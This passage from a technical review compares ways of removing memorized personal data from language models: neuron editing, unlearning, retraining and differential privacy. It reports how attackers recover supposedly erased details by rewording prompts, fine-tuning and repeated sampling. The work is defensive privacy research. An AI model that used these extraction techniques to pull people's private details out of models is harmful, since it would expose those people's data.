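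The privacy neurons found with masks were spread almost evenly across the layers, whereas most of DEPN's were in BERT's upper layers. The two studies used different models and methods, so it's unclear which explains the discrepancy. Chang's comparison of one layer with many fits the even spread better. The two results could also both be correct, because a learned mask identifies neurons that can usefully be removed together, while Wu's score measures how sensitive the output is to each neuron.

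Chen and colleagues also found that masks for two separate sets of dates overlapped heavily, while masks for different categories, such as dates and people's names, overlapped less. They called this specificity, but the masks were specific only to a type of information. This fits Wu's finding that editing neurons for some phone numbers also protected most of the others.

### Successful edits at random locations

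Researchers often treat a successful edit as confirmation that they found the right place. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests this assumption with an existing method for making a model more truthful. The method picks the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, then adds to those activations a vector based on the average difference between the two. APNEAP computes its steering vector in a similar way.

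With this edit, the chosen heads did much better than random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Most researchers would have taken this as strong evidence for localization, but the result depended on the edit. When Wang and Veitch replaced the simple vector with one they trained to make true answers more probable than false ones, random heads often did as well as the chosen heads, and both did about as well as fine-tuning with no restriction on which heads could change. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had looked promising under the localization method.

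They suggested that the original comparison was misleading because the method used the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the edit. If a head separates true and false answers poorly, the vector computed for it may be mostly noise, so the edit fails there even if a better edit would work.

DEPN's success therefore doesn't establish that BERT stored the phone numbers in the neurons that Wu switched off. But this is mainly a problem for the scientific claim about where data is stored. DEPN doesn't optimize its edit, and location made a large difference to the unoptimized edit in Wang and Veitch's experiment too. Their experiment also concerned truthfulness and attention heads, which are quite different from the memorized text and feed-forward neurons that DEPN targets.

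### Data planted in known locations

A localization method may fail to improve an edit simply because it finds the wrong place. To rule this out, researchers need to know in advance where the data is stored and then test removal there. Two studies have done this, both with unlearning methods that train the model further to suppress the unwanted data.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) first tested three existing localization methods. Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had to forget a tenth of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. Each method chose 10% of the feed-forward output vectors, and unlearning could change only those. The main score combined forgetting and retention over the whole course of unlearning (higher is better). Choosing vectors at random beat all three methods on both models, scoring 0.529 on Llama 3.1, against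 0.491 to 0.525 for the localization methods, and 0.582 on OLMo 2, against 0.508 to 0.542.

Next they planted the data in a known location. They trained each model on the material to be kept, using all of its parameters, and then on the material to be forgotten, changing only a random 10% of the output vectors. They then ran unlearning either on those vectors or on a different random 10%. Targeting the true location gave no significant advantage across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures (every p-value was above 0.3). With one common method on Llama, the score was 0.619 at the true location and 0.625 elsewhere.

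Lee and colleagues tested whether this was because unlearning methods use only the model's final output. They trained the output of each feed-forward layer to match the same layer's output in a model that had never seen the data. The wrong vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as the right ones. This agrees with the override explanation from the GPT-J experiments, and a faulty localization method cannot explain the result here.

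Still, their design gave localization little chance to protect other knowledge, because every parameter, including those at the target location, had been trained on the material to be kept. They also measured only what the model remembered after unlearning, not whether an attacker could recover the forgotten data. Location might matter more for preventing that recovery. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) found that certain localized edits disrupted a model's latent knowledge more than any other method they compared, which made the unlearning more robust to several kinds of attack.

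In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested where unlearning changes a model and how robust it is, using data much closer to Wu's. They planted the personal details of 1,200 invented people in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups, three to forget and three to keep. Each group's data could change only its own random 5% of the eligible parameters, so the data to forget and the data to keep went into separate parameters. With 1% or 2%, the models didn't memorize the details reliably.

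They then tested three methods. AlphaEdit is a descendant of ROME, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to train, and SimNPO is an unlearning method with no localization step. For comparison they built OracleGrad, a simple unlearning method that they restricted to the true location. The localization score is the probability that a randomly chosen parameter from the right location shows more sign of targeted change than one from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. These are the results for the 1-billion-parameter model:

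| Method | Localization score | Email tokens still reproduced (%) | Phone-number tokens still reproduced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 39.4 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 1.7 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 6.3 |

None of the three ordinary methods changed the parameters that stored the data much more than other parameters. MemFlex and SimNPO still suppressed phone numbers almost completely, which is more evidence that a model can stop producing data even when the changes don't target where it stored them. Knowing the true location helped a lot with email addresses but not with phone numbers. It also seemed to limit side effects in the larger model, where SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5.

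Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the data would resurface by fine-tuning the edited models on a separate set of personal details and then prompting them repeatedly for the details the edits were meant to remove. Many email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after OracleGrad. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex. Knowing where the data was stored therefore helped least with the kind of data on which Wu mainly tested DEPN.

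Boglioni and colleagues concluded that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. Their results are encouraging for localization, but they don't separate the effect of location from that of the unlearning method, because OracleGrad and SimNPO train towards different objectives. A fairer control would have applied OracleGrad's objective to an equally large set of wrong parameters, as Lee and colleagues did with their methods. OracleGrad also benefits from having the two kinds of data in separate parameters, because it can't directly overwrite the details the model is supposed to keep. Ordinary models don't separate data this way, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledged that memories in such models may not be very localized.

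Neither study tested integrated gradients, so for Wu's kind of score the closest evidence from planted data is still Chang's first benchmark.

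## Neuron editing compared with unlearning and retraining, 2022–2026

A developer who doubts that localization helps can train the model to forget without first searching for neurons. Researchers call this unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had not been in its training set. Exact unlearning means retraining from scratch on the remaining data. Approximate unlearning covers all the methods that need less computation but offer no proof that the data is gone. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, counts edits to knowledge neurons among the approximate methods, so DEPN and APNEAP belong there too. Differential privacy instead limits memorization during training.

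| Approach | What it promises | Basis of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the data | The removed text has no influence on the new model | The new model never saw it |
| Differential privacy | No single example can influence the model beyond a set limit | Mathematical proof |
| Approximate unlearning by fine-tuning | Good results on the tests run | Those tests |
| Neuron editing | Good results on the tests run | Those tests |

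Retraining guarantees unlearning but not privacy, although *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) credits it with guaranteeing both. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu et al., 2025) gives examples of text that models still completed word for word after a filter had removed it from the training data. One is a numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office, which a model can piece together from other sources. A phone number is much harder to infer, but a model can often work out a work email address from the person's name and employer.

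Retraining a model without some people's data can also put other people's privacy at risk. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed the training examples most vulnerable to a privacy attack, and examples that had been safe became vulnerable to the same attack. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in language models, which can memorize some personal data as a result of other personal data being removed. So something like Wu's privacy seesaw also occurs without neuron editing.

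In differential privacy, a number called epsilon (ε) sets the limit. For any possible result of training,

$$P(\text{result with the example}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{result without it}) + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two cases swapped. The term δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1, including one person's email can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, which is a weak promise on paper. The limit also applies to each example separately, so it protects a phone number much less if the number appears in fifty emails.

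Protection can be stronger in practice than the formal limit suggests. For *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on human rights cases and sampled thousands of passages from it. Without protection, the samples contained 10.92% of the names, places and ethnic or national labels in the training text. The share fell to 5.38% at ε = 8 and 1.97% at ε = 1, while perplexity rose from 9.14 to 12.00 and 14.97.

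### Gradient ascent

The usual baseline for approximate unlearning comes from Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss $L$, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability. Jang and colleagues reversed the sign for the text to be forgotten:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla L(\theta)$$

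Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th token and $\eta$ is the step size. Each step makes the text a little less probable, and the developer repeats the step until the model no longer reproduces the text.

DEPN zeroes its chosen neurons once, whereas gradient ascent can change every weight slightly and recalculates the direction of the change after each step. Gradient ascent can therefore be used without first finding where the model stored the text.

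It is hard to know when to stop gradient ascent. The loss has no upper limit, so training can continue long after the model has forgotten the text and ruin the model. Jang and colleagues measured how much of the text a model reproduces from prompts of different lengths, and how many of its tokens the model predicts correctly. As *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) explains, they counted a text as forgotten once both measures fell below the average for text from a validation set. This standard is stricter than requiring only a drop from the starting value. DEPN would fail a similar test on phone numbers, which remained far more exposed than in a model that never saw the emails.

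### Suppressing a text and erasing it

A single exposure score doesn't distinguish between a model that has stopped producing the text on the tested prompt, one that has stopped producing it on any prompt, and one whose weights no longer contain the information. The score is direct evidence only about the tested prompt, and even there the model may still produce the text despite its lower rank.

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, showed that results can depend heavily on how outputs are generated, even when the prompt stays the same. They edited OLMo-7B to suppress 634 passages that it had reproduced from books and web pages. When the edited model always chose its most likely next token, it still closely reproduced 14.5% of them. When they generated 21 outputs per prompt by several methods, the figure rose to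 24.5%. REVS, an earlier editing method, did slightly better on the first test (12.6%) but clearly worse on the second (32.0%). On a subset of 100 passages, increasing the number of outputs from 21 to 76 raised the share recovered under both editing methods. No finite set of tests can establish that a passage is unrecoverable on every prompt.

Tests on outputs are even less informative about the weights. Hakimi and colleagues also tried activation steering, which changes no weights, and it left 28.4% of the passages recoverable, close to the result of their weight edit. APNEAP also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without its vector. That may be acceptable for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but APNEAP gives no protection once the company publishes the weights. A developer could build a fixed vector into the layer's bias term, but the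 weights that produced the private text would still be there.

Researchers have repeatedly recovered data from models after unlearning. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained on Enron data and news. They asked the model for people's details directly, then ran harder tests that simulated an active attacker. In the results below, the unlearning methods had access to a fifth of the private data, and their recovery figures cover only that fifth. The last column is a question-answering score on news; higher is better.

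| Model | Recovered by direct question (%) | Recovered in the hardest test (%) | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.53 | 60.60 | 27.35 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.49 | 54.27 | 26.71 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 18.32 | 8.35 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.02 | 13.14 | 26.69 |

Gradient ascent looked almost as good as retraining on direct questions, but in the hardest test it closed only about an eighth of the gap between the original model and the retrained one. The simulated attacker put more effort into the gradient-ascent model than into the other two, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to gradient ascent. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal states on the private data, came much closer to retraining but badly damaged the model's answers about the news.

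The retrained model's 13% shows that some details can be recovered even if the model never memorized them, because it can guess them from similar examples. This is a bigger problem on GPT-2 Large, where the recovery rate was 42.1% for the retrained model and 46.7% for the original, so the test barely distinguishes the two. Gradient ascent lowered the rate to 22.7%, well below retraining, but the model's question-answering score also fell to zero. A recovery rate below the retrained model's is probably a sign of damage, since little can be recovered from a broken model.

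None of the 19 methods selects neurons, so we can't tell from the study how well DEPN or APNEAP would perform. Rewording the prompt bypassed most of DEPN's effect, so there is little reason to expect DEPN to resist a determined attacker.

### Why forgetting spreads to other people's data

In the same experiments, the methods weakened recall of untargeted private data about as much as recall of the targeted data. With one variant of gradient ascent, the hardest test recovered 53.1% of the targeted details and 53.3% of the others. Chen, Wang and colleagues call this a ripple effect and investigated what determines how it spreads.

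A person's place in the network of who emailed whom at Enron didn't predict how much information about them the model lost (r = −0.04). Similarity between the model's internal states for different people's details predicted the loss weakly (r = 0.36 at best). Gradient similarity was the strongest predictor (r = 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for another method, NPO).

The last result is roughly what one would expect from the mathematics. Suppose gradient ascent takes a small step to forget text $A$. The loss on another text $B$ then becomes approximately

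$$L_B(\theta + \eta \nabla L_A) \approx L_B(\theta) + \eta\, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the model forgets $B$ as well. If the product is negative, $B$ becomes more probable. Two phone numbers can have similar gradients because they follow the same phrase in an email, even if their owners don't know each other.

This could plausibly explain the privacy seesaw. Most other data would become less exposed along with the targets, as most of Wu's untargeted phone numbers did, while a minority with opposing gradients would become more exposed. Chen, Wang and colleagues report one such case, an email address whose log-probability rose by 3.74 after unlearning, making it about 42 times as likely if they used natural logarithms. But they studied how forgetting spreads and didn't try to explain why some data became more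 exposed.

DEPN does not follow a gradient when it edits, so the explanation needs adapting. The nearest equivalent is a neuron that makes one phone number more likely and another less likely. Switching it off would protect the first number but expose the second. One could test this by checking whether the deleted neurons had negative attribution scores for the phone numbers that became more exposed.

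Hughes and colleagues suggest another cause. They traced the circuits, or networks of connected components, through which models reveal names, places and ethnic or national labels. In GPT-2 Large, the circuits for any two of these categories shared 65% to 70% of their components but only 24% to 30% of the connections between components. Removing a component to suppress one category would therefore disturb the others. This explains why an edit has side effects, but not why exposure should rise.

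### Knowing what to erase

All these methods assume that someone can specify the data to be removed. That is easy enough with a search engine. Google receives an average of 47,000 requests a month to remove web pages from its results, and each request identifies a particular page. A language model has no index of the data it has stored, and a person may not know what it holds about them.

Staufer built the WikiMem dataset to test which personal facts a model has memorized. It covers 243 kinds of fact, from occupation to blood type, with more than 5,000 sentence templates. For each fact, he compares the probability the model gives the true statement with those it gives 100 false alternatives. He adjusts the scores for what the model would predict about an unnamed person and about people with similar-looking names, so that a good guess from the name alone counts for less. He treats the fact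 as memorized if the true statement then ranks first.

He tested 15 models on five kinds of fact about 200 people, half of them well known. A strict count includes a fact only if it appears consistently across different phrasings. By that count, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorized 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people. If one successful phrasing is enough, the figure for well-known people is over 80%. The lenient count is more relevant to erasure, because an attacker needs only one phrasing that works.

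WikiMem's limits matter for Wu's problem because even the lesser-known people it covers have entries in Wikidata, a public database, and it tested facts such as occupation and place of birth. Finding a private individual's phone number in a model is harder, since the auditor must already have the number to test for it. DEPN requires both the private text and a prompt that leads to it.

### Alternatives to zeroing neurons

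Zeroing a neuron removes everything it does, including its part in unrelated predictions. Output vector editing, the method of Hakimi and colleagues, leaves the activation alone and rewrites what the neuron adds to the model's internal state. To make a neuron oppose the next word of a memorized passage, it changes the neuron's output vector by

$$\Delta v = \delta\,(U U^{\top})^{-1} u$$

where $U$ has a column for each token in the vocabulary, $u$ is the column for the unwanted one, and $\delta$ is the requested change in that token's score. The inverse matrix keeps changes to other tokens' scores small, much as $C^{-1}$ protects other associations in ROME.

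With about five such changes per passage, 24.5% of the passages remained recoverable, compared with 71.9% when Hakimi and colleagues zeroed the same neurons. That is strong evidence against zeroing, although they didn't run DEPN or APNEAP. But in other contexts that called for one of the suppressed tokens, the edited model lost 19.3% of the predictions it had previously got right, compared with 4.1% for REVS. After 100 edits in a row, perplexity rose by an average of 52.9 from a starting value of 16.6. REVS also suppressed more passages on all three of the other models tested. Hakimi and colleagues say they have reduced reproduction but have not shown that the information is gone.

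Another approach edits individual weights instead of whole neurons. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features linked to 1,500 invented private facts, then zeroed only the weights most involved in those features. The edited Gemma 2 models failed to give the private answer about 80% of the time, compared with 65% after zeroing whole neurons. For reworded questions, one of DEPN's main weaknesses, the figures were 70% and 25%. The models also answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly, compared with 20% after neuron editing. The neuron method followed Dai's approach, not DEPN, and the study didn't test whether an attacker could recover the facts.

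In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) replace each memorized detail with a dummy such as "mail@domain.com" and spread the change over the feed-forward layers in proportion to how much each contributed to the output. They don't select a few neurons or layers, partly because of evidence that locating knowledge doesn't show where to edit it. On GPT-J, their method cut successful extractions with prompts from the training data from 2,655 to 5, while MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once, left 20. The starting figure is uncertain because the paper's breakdown by type adds up to 2,179 before the edit. Successful extractions with prompts that named the person without quoting the training text fell from 114 to none, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 10.88 to 10.89.

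This result is much better than DEPN's on its largest batch of phone numbers, but the two methods have not been tested in the same experiment. Ruzzetti and colleagues also found no case where the edited model revealed a correct private detail that the original had not. That is encouraging about the seesaw, though counting leaks would miss a number that became more exposed but was still not revealed. They didn't test whether an attacker who can alter the model could recover the private details.

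PATCH is the only one of these four methods that its developers compared directly with APNEAP. Hughes and colleagues cut the connections important for all three categories of personal detail. On GPT-2 Large, this reduced the share of details revealed from 10.9% to about 1.8%, compared with 7.1% for APNEAP. Perplexity stayed within a point of the unprotected model's. On a small Llama model, APNEAP left the share almost unchanged (2.86% before and 2.89% after). On at least four of the six models, differential privacy at ε = 8 also protected more details than APNEAP, the reverse of what Wu and colleagues had found, but it increased perplexity more.

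PATCH doesn't solve the problem of a single person's request, because it weakens the model's use of names, places and ethnic or national labels in general. The attack in these experiments started from empty prompts, so it didn't test what someone who already knows part of the text could extract. When Hughes and colleagues added PATCH to a GPT-2 Large model trained with differential privacy, the model revealed only about 1% of the details, but around 80% of those it produced were genuine. The combination loses differential privacy's strict guarantee, because they used the private training data to find the circuits and ε doesn't account for that. They recommend finding the circuits on separate data if the guarantee has to hold.
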